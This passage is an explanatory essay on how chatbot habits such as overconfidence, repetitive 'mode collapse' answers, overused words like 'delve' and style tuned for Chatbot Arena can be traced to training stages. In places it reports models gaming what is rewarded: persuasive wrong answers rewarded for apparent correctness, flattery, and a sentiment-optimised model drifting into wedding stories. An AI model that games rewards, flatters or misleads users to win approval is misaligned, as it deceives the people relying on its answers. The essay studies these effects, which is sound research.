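The simplest test is to compare checkpoints from successive training stages. If confidence comes from imitating web text, it should already be visible in the base model. If it comes from raters' preferences, it should increase mostly during preference training, and if it comes from right-or-wrong rewards, it should increase when programs check the answers. The Tülu 3 figures for probabilities show little overconfidence in the base model and increases at all three later stages. This counts against web text as the source of the high probabilities, and against any explanation that relies on raters alone. Equivalent measurements of tone would be more useful to someone reasoning from outputs, but these studies did not track tone across checkpoints.

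An investigator can also change only the reward, as Leng and colleagues did for stated certainty. Wen and colleagues report in an appendix that when they rewarded correctness instead of apparent correctness, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. This is evidence that the persuasive wrong answers came from what was rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning in general. A similar test of Kalai and colleagues' argument would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with no penalty for errors and one with a three-point penalty, and compare how often each abstained. If the copies also differed in tone, grading would explain more of the assertive wording than the arithmetic suggests.

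Imitation is the least tested of the three. A developer could train two base models on the same facts, one on the original text and one on a version with more expressions of doubt, then give both the same later training. None of the studies described here included this comparison. An easier test would compare subjects. Medical writing hedges more than trivia does, so a tone learned by imitation should be more cautious about drugs than about film directors, even where the model is equally accurate. If raters had selected the tone, it should be most assertive on subjects where the facts were hardest for them to check.

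## Repetitive answers in text-davinci-002, wrongly traced to RLHF

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will also repeat itself. In November 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described an extreme case in a post now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered to developers shortly before it released ChatGPT.

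When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It did so at temperature 1, where a model draws each token with the probability it has assigned. Many of the tokens had a probability above 99%. An older base model, davinci, gave varied replies.

When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. The newer model, text-davinci-002, gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. Rewording the request often changed the most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, but that number still had a probability of 10 to 70%. The distribution was lopsided even when the prompt said the number came from a fair die.

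janus also changed the model's answers partway through and let it continue. After a new sentence about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the answer about bugs still closed with the same final sentence, word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, but until then it stayed close to the usual template.

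janus called this "mode collapse", after a common fault in an older kind of generative model, and the post's original title ended with the words "due to RLHF".

### How a guess became a fact

OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus learned this from several sources and published a correction on 19 November. OpenAI then released an index of its models, which listed text-davinci-002 as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

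The correction acknowledges the mistake and describes why RLHF had seemed a likely and satisfying explanation. A model trained to predict text does best by spreading its probability over everything plausible, so near-certainty about an arbitrary outcome seemed unlikely to come from that kind of training. Reinforcement learning, however, was known to reduce variety. The recurring endings also suggested to janus that training had rewarded whole answers.

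For months, janus talked to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody objected. Janus may have mistaken the silence of people who seemed likely to know for confirmation. But the same assumption was widespread, so most of those people probably couldn't have corrected it.

OpenAI's naming made the error easy to make. Its InstructGPT paper used the name "InstructGPT" for models trained with RLHF, and the company then used the same name for models it had trained differently. A sidenote in one of its blog posts mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data, but janus found the sidenote only while writing the correction.

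### What fell and what survived

The correction showed that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. The broader claim, that human judgments had influenced its training, was still true because labellers had chosen which samples the model would imitate.

The two methods would have been very hard to tell apart from outputs alone. Suppose a model perfectly imitates the samples that earned a 7. The filter multiplies each answer's probability under the models that wrote the samples by its chance of earning a 7, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The RLHF formula given earlier, applied to the same starting probabilities, gives the same result whenever r/β equals the logarithm of that chance.

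The model's frequent choice of 97 is much harder to trace to the labellers. If the models that wrote the samples had chosen all 101 numbers equally often, labellers would have had to give 97 top marks about 11 times as often as any other number to raise its share to 10%, and about 230 times as often to raise it to 70%. A labeller has no obvious reason to think 97 a better random number than 58, and someone rating one answer at a time can't see that the model keeps giving the same one.

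The models that wrote the samples may already have favoured 97. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up an effect of RLHF by imitating their samples.

Chance could also have produced a favourite number. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, and show that random variation between training runs tends to raise that probability. For example, if a model perfectly imitated a sample of ten numbers drawn fairly from a set of 100, two of its answers would match about 11% of the time on average, compared with 1% for fair draws. This resembles genetic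 drift, which makes isolated animal populations differ without selection.

But supervised fine-tuning can also increase variety. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on human answers to three social surveys. Three began with too little variety, and with enough data all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started with too much variety and others with too little, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the level in human solutions.

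### A sibling model trained with RLHF

In late 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Researchers could now compare it with text-davinci-002, which had the same base model but different later training. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post also from Conjecture, reports the results.

The post measures variety by the entropy of the next token, which is the sum of −p log p over the possible tokens. For 101 equally likely numbers, the entropy is 4.6. If 97 has half the probability and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 3.0.

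On janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, two from janus and two imitating computer sessions, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than either trained model's. These measurements are rough because OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only some tokens.

The first version of the post used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that both trained models came from code-davinci-002, so the post's author repeated the comparison with that model. The observations changed little, except that davinci had by far the lowest entropy on some prompts, which code-davinci-002 never did. janus had already suspected that davinci was the wrong baseline, but had found that the two base models gave very similar random numbers. In the same month, OpenAI began withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, which made the comparison harder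 for outsiders to repeat.

The follow-up also weakened one of janus's reasons for suspecting RLHF. At first, janus thought that the model was overfitting to cautious answers to controversial questions in its fine-tuning data. That explanation no longer seemed sufficient when the model kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator leaving, since few training examples could have resembled the story. But davinci, the base model, also produced a departure in six of ten attempts at a low temperature of 0.3. The repeated ending may therefore have come more from the prompt than from anything OpenAI did after training the base model.

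The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty kept text-davinci-003's entropy close to the base model's, but says the mathematical bound may be too loose to matter in practice. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a weak penalty would give little protection. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes collapse even when the reward is not flawed.

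*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites four earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made models' samples less diverse. janus may well have been right about RLHF in general, despite being wrong about text-davinci-002.

### The same ending in different words

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had used both models extensively for poetry, was not persuaded by the entropy results. In a reply to the follow-up, Gwern described text-davinci-003 as much more repetitive than text-davinci-002. It wrote greeting-card verse and kept rhyming when told not to, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms.

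Gwern argued that entropy per token can miss sameness across whole texts. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn that all lead to victory. Similarly, a model could choose freely among ten words at each point in a story and still end every story alike. Gwern suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The follow-up's author had tried this, but the method put similar answers far apart.

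Gwern's example was a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to maximise a score for positive sentiment. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about it. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the story developed plausibly into the wedding, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about one. The anecdote is second-hand and has no published figures, and according to Christiano the prompts all came from a fiction dataset.

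Here the reward was known to be for positive sentiment, so there is little doubt about what caused the repetition. Weddings were apparently the most positive subject the model had written about. An investigator who saw only the stories might have guessed that OpenAI rewarded weddings themselves.

Later measurements support Gwern's point about wording and meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. Variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished chat model. Variety of wording stayed about the same or increased. On story prompts, the reasoning model's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

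### Which stage removes variety

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much variety of meaning each training stage removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both models that went through it. The reasoning model probably lost so much at that stage because it learned from the answers of only two other models. The chat model's example answers came from more sources, but its fine-tuning began from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so the first two rows do not isolate the effect of the datasets. The last row does not rule out RLHF as a cause, because programs checked many of the answers in those runs and most of the runs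 had no reward for qualities such as good storytelling.

Losing some of this variety was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one set of programming tasks, 38% of the reduction in variety remained, so most of the reduction came from having fewer wrong answers. A language-model judge also preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Raters could therefore choose the better story in every comparison without noticing that the better stories were all alike.

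In other models, the loss of variety is spread differently across training stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the variety of OLMo 2 7B's answers fell at SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *TMS* (2026) describes how SFT can reduce variety even when no one rates the answers. When a problem has many valid solutions but the training data contains only one, imitation makes that solution more likely and the others less likely. On mathematics problems, SFT improved accuracy but sharply reduced the variety of answers.

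Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to a controlled test of whether collapse reveals the training method. They trained models to always favour the same side in everyday dilemmas between two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the models mostly favour that side on new questions, including ones about areas of life left out of training. With SFT, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. A one-sided habit in a finished model is therefore poor evidence that its developer used RLHF.

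According to Gwern's later note *Generative AI mode collapse*, models trained without RLHF have also learned to write with little variety by imitating ChatGPT's text.

### Whether raters prefer typical text

The explanations so far concern training methods and example answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that repetitive answers come from raters' preference for familiar, predictable text. If so, preference training would reduce variety even with a perfect reward model.

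Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset, where human raters had judged both answers in each pair equally correct. They measured typicality as the average log probability per token under a base model. When the answers in a pair differed by one standard deviation in typicality, the more typical one was 17 percentage points more likely than the other to get the higher helpfulness rating. With a second base model, the difference was 19 points. Equally correct answers can still differ in other qualities, such as clarity, which might also make text more predictable.

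To derive the effect on a trained model, they add α log π_ref(y|x) to the reward, where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The formula for RLHF then gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where r_true is the reward for everything else. Their first estimate of α is 0.57. With β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and a joke that was twice as probable as an equally good one would become about 100 times as probable.

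This example overstates what the data show, because the estimate of α applies to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent α is 200 times smaller, and γ is only about 1.03. Even that γ could matter, since long answers differ in probability by far more than two to one, but sharpening as drastic as in the example would occur only for very short answers.

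Random numbers are a good test of typicality bias, the preference for typical text, because they are very short answers. When all answers are equally good, this bias makes the reference model's most likely answers even more likely without changing their order. Davinci's most likely number was 42, and janus found no apparent correlation between text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers and that of either possible base model. Typicality bias might therefore explain an excess of 42, but not of 97, unless 97 was already the most likely answer from the models that wrote the training samples.

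*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes to remedy the problem by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked no better than just asking for many answers, so the improvement is little evidence of whether typicality bias caused the problem.

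A recent pattern in model-written stories is as puzzling as the frequent use of 97. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, each from a different developer. Just over half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% contained the name Elias. The name appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 4.0 in the web fiction used to train Olmo 3's base model. Typicality bias would not obviously favour such a rare name, although a base model might use it more often when asked simply to "write a story".

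Hamilton and Mimno also searched the later training data of Olmo 3, whose reasoning model was one of the four. At least one of 11 characteristic words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The higher rate at the DPO stage does not show that preference training selected for these words, because the count covers only the chosen answer in each pair. If the rejected answers contained these words just as often, the pairs did not directly train the model to prefer them.

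## "Delve" and other overused words

By early 2024, readers of scientific papers had noticed that words such as "delve" and "intricate" had suddenly become much more common. Many people blamed ChatGPT. Some also blamed the people who had rated its answers, some of whom lived in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" was thought to be common. Two researchers at Florida State University set out to test such explanations without access to OpenAI's data.

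Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and ranked them by how much more common they had become between 2020 and 2024. They went down the list, skipping words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

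Each of the 21 words had to stand out in two separate comparisons, so few of them are likely to be flukes. The table gives the rates per million words for five of them. The last column shows each word's highest rate in any of four collections of mostly human text: PubMed, the preprint site arXiv, Wikipedia, and a collection made up mainly of news.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Highest rate in the four collections |
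|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 3.2 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 17.9 |
| underscore | 18.1 | 1,365.1 | 7.9 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 14.1 |

### Rival causes

Juzek and Ward list several possible causes of the overuse: the text used to train the base model, the example answers used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, an association with scientific writing, raters' preferences, and settings such as temperature. More than one could contribute.

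They used the four collections as a stand-in for the base model's training text, which OpenAI has not published. They conclude that ChatGPT uses the 21 words far more often than any of the collections does. This is true of most of the words, including "delves", but "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are each more common in at least one collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts. The check also doesn't measure how often the example answers used these words.

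To test the theory about regional English, Juzek and Ward looked up the words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. That is weak evidence about "delve", because most of the samples contain only about a million words. In the news collection and Wikipedia, the four forms of the verb together appear about three or four times per million words, so even a doubled rate in one country would be hard to detect.

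Juzek and Ward also compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 by measuring how uncertain each was about the next word as it read an abstract. The chat model was less uncertain on both human and ChatGPT abstracts, but the difference was larger for ChatGPT's (0.75) than for the human ones (0.57). Because the two versions share an architecture, Juzek and Ward infer that fine-tuning or RLHF matters more than architecture. They acknowledge that some other property of ChatGPT's prose could explain the difference.

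Finally, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT-3.5 had written one abstract with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. Overall, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). In the half of the pairs where a form of "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they had no clear preference.

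Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also criticise their own materials, because an abstract that has to include "surpasses" will probably be worse if the paper doesn't report that one thing exceeded another, whatever people think of the word.

### A base model and its chat version

Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided forcing words into the text. It used two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct. Instruct is Base after further training, including DPO. The researchers cut each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had both models continue the first half. This gave them 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

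They then calculated how much more often Instruct used each word than Base did. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million, or about 84-fold. "Underscore" rose about 29-fold. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The 814 also included 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had described as overused by language models. Comparing a chat model with its base model therefore seems a good way to find overused words.

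The sizes of the increases are much less reliable. A rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in Base's text, so a single extra "nuanced" could have cut the 84-fold rise by a third or a half. Of the 19 words in the paper's list of the largest increases, 14 have that same rate in Base. Some of them, such as "radar" and "theanine", evidently come from the subjects of a few abstracts. Instruct used "nuanced" more than 100 times, so the rise is real, but it could have been 40-fold or 100-fold.

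The comparison also can't show which part of the later training was responsible. Besides DPO, Instruct differs from Base in instruction tuning (a form of SFT), preparation for using software tools, and safety training. Juzek and Ward reply that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse of words, and that learning from raters is therefore the most plausible cause. But their first study listed fine-tuning examples as a possible cause and did not examine any. If another chatbot wrote the examples, Instruct could have learned that chatbot's overused words by imitation.

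### Re-enacting the rating task

Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They scored each word by dividing its percentage increase by 1,000, so "nuanced" scores about 8.3 and "of", which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores.

They had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept only those that had 90 to 110 words and contained none of the 21 words from the first study, including "delve". For each original, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then chose the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score, while matching the two versions in length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. A single "nuanced" adds more than 7.2 to an abstract's score, so the selection depended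 heavily on a few words whose increases were poorly measured.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 raters online, 90% of them in African countries and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each rater compared 20 of the pairs, plus five that served as checks. The researchers excluded 187 participants (46.8%), most for failing attention checks and some for answering faster than they could have read the text. The remaining raters gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

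The exclusions are normal for online studies, but here they may have removed some of the most relevant participants. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters use certain words as a sign of quality because words are quicker to judge than content. If so, participants who skim should have the strongest preference for those words.

The preference also may not be real. The paper's main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each pair of abstracts received about 135 of them. If people liked one abstract for some unrelated reason, the test would count that reason about 135 times. A second analysis, which allows for differences between pairs and between people, gives a result of 0.524 with a z value of 33.2. That z value measures the distance from zero, but indifference would be 0.5. These figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so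 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above indifference (p ≈ 0.13). This suggests a preference but falls well short of establishing one.

"Nuanced", the word that had risen most in Llama, seems to have had the opposite effect and put raters off. In pairs whose high-scoring version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this afterwards, and the percentages imply that only about eight of the 30 pairs had the word in the high-scoring version.

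### From a slight preference to a common word

Juzek and Ward argue that raters' preferences for certain words may be too slight to notice and still have a large effect after training. The arithmetic supports this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. By the exponential formula given earlier, fully optimised training would multiply the odds of the high-scoring version by exp(0.096/β), which is 2.6 if β is 0.1 and 6.8 if β is 0.05.

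However, the gap of 0.096 is between whole abstracts that differed in many words. If five words contributed equally to it, each would account for about 0.019, and training would raise the odds of using each one by 21% at β = 0.1, or by 47% at β = 0.05.

The increases in Llama's word use were far larger. At β = 0.1, an 84-fold rise in the odds of "nuanced" would need a reward gap of 0.44, so raters would have to choose the version with the word about 61% of the time, or between 55% and 56% at β = 0.05. If the 46.6% found in the experiment reflected the word alone, training on these raters at β = 0.1 would have cut the word's odds to about a quarter of their original value.

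A reward model could account for part of the difference by exaggerating what raters like, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with jargon. DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also overshoot raters' preferences when there are few comparisons for a given choice. Neither explains why "nuanced" rose if the original raters felt the same way about it as these raters did.

Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they tested one family of models in one language and could not fully reproduce raters' working conditions. The high-scoring abstracts may also have differed in sentence structure or other habits, although the researchers saw no clear pattern when they read the pairs. They conclude that learning from raters is at least partly responsible for the overuse.

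Later papers differ in how they describe Juzek and Ward's work. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says that they found preference tuning to be the most likely origin of words such as "delve". Neither of their experiments supports this for "delve" itself, because raters disliked the word in the first and never saw it in the second. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) more accurately describes the first study as leaving the question open. It then extends the preference-tuning explanation from single words to a construction in which a writer denies one thing to assert another, and admits that this extension is an inference.

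### Tracing words through the stages of training

Open models with a checkpoint from each training stage allow a more direct test, because they show the effects of SFT and preference training separately. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 chat models to "pick a word", and they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then repeated the request about 200 times with each checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B, a later and larger relative of the models described earlier.

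The base model never answered "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but it fell to 7% after DPO and to 2% after the final reinforcement learning. The whole rise came before any preference training, which an outsider could have seen by comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint. Someone who had only the base and finished models, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama, would have seen a rise from 0% to 2% and might have credited it to raters, even though the later stages made the word less common.

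This is the clearest case of a word entering through imitation, though it is only one word in one model. Two smaller models with the same kinds of checkpoint never answered "serendipity" in 50 tries at any stage. The word is also rare in the SFT data, appearing in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of those examples show the output of a simulated random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The model may have learned the word from these examples, but nobody has retrained it without them to check.

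The pattern is different for whole constructions. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in five families of open models. It became more common at SFT in all five, and again at DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In the public preference data for those two families, chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction.

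Peng and colleagues also made counterfactual pairs by reversing the order to "Y, not X". Even where the context didn't call for the contrast, three of five reward models favoured the original order in 68 to 77% of non-tied comparisons. This is good evidence that some raters reward the construction itself. The checkpoint evidence is weaker because, as the researchers stress, it shows when the construction became more common but not why.

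Ten of the 12 open-model checkpoints used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human writing and between 2.4 and 8.7 times in five commercial models. The rise from stage to stage is therefore mostly towards the human rate, and it may not have the same cause as the excess in commercial models.

The English phrase "rather than" showed a different pattern in one of the same model families. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B each write 100 scientific papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The phrase appeared in fewer than half of each checkpoint's papers and was no more common in the finished model than after SFT. The generated papers were short, so the experiment could have missed a small increase.

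Yet Zamaraeva and colleagues also report that raters in public preference data, and open reward models, favour the phrase, so a preference among raters is evidently not enough to produce an excess. The models that used the phrase heavily were recent commercial ones. GPT-6-sol, for example, used it about twice per 1,000 words, compared with 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019. The researchers suspect that the companies' preference data and objectives are responsible, but this is again an inference from outputs, because the companies have not published the data.

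They also found that instructions can make models use "rather than" more. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the models that wrote the answers were given randomly assigned principles, and those told to be honest used the phrase more. Because the assignment was random, the instruction must have caused the difference. A developer who rewarded honesty could therefore get more of the phrase as a correlated response, even if no rater liked it.

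Evidence on punctuation is thinner. *The Last Fingerprint* reports that GPT-4.1 writes 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, versus an average of 3.2 in eight published human essays. The paper attributes differences between developers' models to RLHF. Its main evidence is the small Llama model described earlier, whose chat version lost the base model's few em dashes. That comparison has the same weakness as Juzek and Ward's, because SFT could have removed the em dashes instead. The rate in the human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so whether GPT-4.1 overuses em dashes depends on which writers it is compared with.

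No single training stage accounts for all these habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked several that Tülu 3 had learned during SFT and found that later stages generally did not remove them, but sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them in ways the researchers could not predict. Qiu and colleagues found that DPO made the wording of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 more alike. Preference training on similar judgments might be expected to have this effect, but the same organisation made both models, so they may share much else.

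Overused words also vary with the kind of text. *Antislop* (2025) found that "flickered" was one of the most overused words in 66 of the 67 models it compared, yet few scientific abstracts would contain it. An explanation based on the tastes of people who rate academic prose would not also explain "flickered". A later section covers an odder case, creature words in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

If training on mostly English data instilled these preferences, models should also overuse translations of the same words in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in model-written English continuations and 16 times in the human text. The Korean study reports that a verb with a similar meaning is among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. This fits an origin in English training data, but the pattern would be the same whether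 models imitated English example answers or learned from English-speaking raters.

### How raters' tastes change

The results for "delve" and "nuanced" point to a problem with re-enacting the rating task. Raters in 2022 had no reason to associate "delve" with chatbots. By 2024, many people did, and may have marked an abstract down for using it. Raters today can dislike a word because earlier raters' preferences made it common in chatbot output, so their dislike isn't evidence that past training did not select it. A present preference wouldn't prove much either, since people may come to like a style that chatbots have made familiar.

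Repetition can also make a welcome phrase irritating. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the authors, both experienced researchers, labeled uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, and about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that annoyed each of them.

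Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison is part of the cause. A rater may give credit for a careful contrast in one answer but can't see how often the model repeats it. The labellers who might have rated 97 as a random number would have had the same problem.

Developers can respond to complaints, too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes to suit users' preferences. In Juzek and Ward's first study, "delves" was about eight times rarer in GPT-4o mini's abstracts than in ChatGPT-3.5's, while "underscore" was 75 times more common. Juzek and Ward list deliberate intervention, a reaction by raters, and differences in how they produced the two sets of abstracts as possible reasons. If raters or developers did turn against "delve", its decline would be a result of selection, as its rise was, and an investigator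 who looked only for overused words would miss it.

Human writing also changes, so the date of a baseline matters. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and "rather than" was seven times as frequent in the 2026 papers as in those from 2019. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had three Claude models write papers from 2019 titles and abstracts, all three used the phrase significantly more than the original authors had. With titles and abstracts from 2026, none did, probably because many of the 2026 authors had written with a chatbot's help.

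An archive of raters' past choices could serve as the equivalent of a dated baseline. An investigator could take comparisons made before ChatGPT's release and check whether answers with "delve" won more often than similar answers without it. The archive would have to be very large because the word is so rare, but the raters could not have been reacting to the word's reputation as a sign of AI writing.

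## Flattery and chattiness in two releases of April 2025

In April 2025, users noticed that a model from Meta was oddly chatty and that one from OpenAI had become oddly flattering. Both companies soon disclosed something about the cause, so outsiders could partly check their guesses about how the models had been trained, which is seldom possible with commercial chatbots.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

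Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta said the score came from an "experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site's leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

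The obvious guess was that Meta had tuned the leaderboard version to win votes. The site's operators, LMArena (now Arena), published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the newsletter AiNews, called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

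So the guess was roughly right, but neither company explained how Meta had customised the model. Meta could have used preference training, lively example answers or a hidden instruction to be chatty, or picked the chattiest of several candidates.

### How much of the ranking was style

The operators then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder warns that score differences between models are often marginal, so a large drop in rank may reflect a small difference in votes.

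Arena also publishes rankings with "style control", which uses a regression to adjust for length and formatting, much like AlpacaEval 2's length control. In 2024, Arena found that this adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially. Style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth.

If length and formatting had been its only advantages over the released version, the adjustment should have brought the two close together. Fifth place is still far above 32nd, so something else probably contributed. But the comparison is rough because the released version's rank is unadjusted, and a plainer model might rise after adjustment.

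Emojis and a cheerful tone may explain some of the rest. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers into five tones, and the regression also controlled for tone and emoji count. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

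These figures come from ordinary votes, not from counterfactual pairs. Arena acknowledges that cheerful answers may also be better in other ways, in which case the adjustment would wrongly discount that quality. The regression also can't show whether Meta selected for cheerfulness, since a model could have picked up the tone by imitation and benefited from it by luck.

### Picking the winner from many variants

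In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unreleased Meta models in a sample of Arena's contests from the first three months of 2025. Meta was testing them privately just before it released Llama 4, and developers didn't have to publish the scores of such models. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, but Arena has confirmed that it helped Meta and many other developers with private testing.

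Private testing lets a developer select for a feature without training for it. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, made by small changes in data and settings. They average four emojis per answer, with a standard deviation of two, and a variant's emoji count has a correlation of 0.5 with its score. The developer keeps the highest-scoring variant.

The best of 27 normally distributed scores is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's emoji use should therefore be about 0.5 × 2.0 = 1 standard deviation above the variants' average, which is six emojis per answer. The developer didn't train any variant to use more emojis, and may not have counted them.

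Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for best-of-N sampling that also covers this case. Choosing the best of N candidates changes the average amount of a feature g by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

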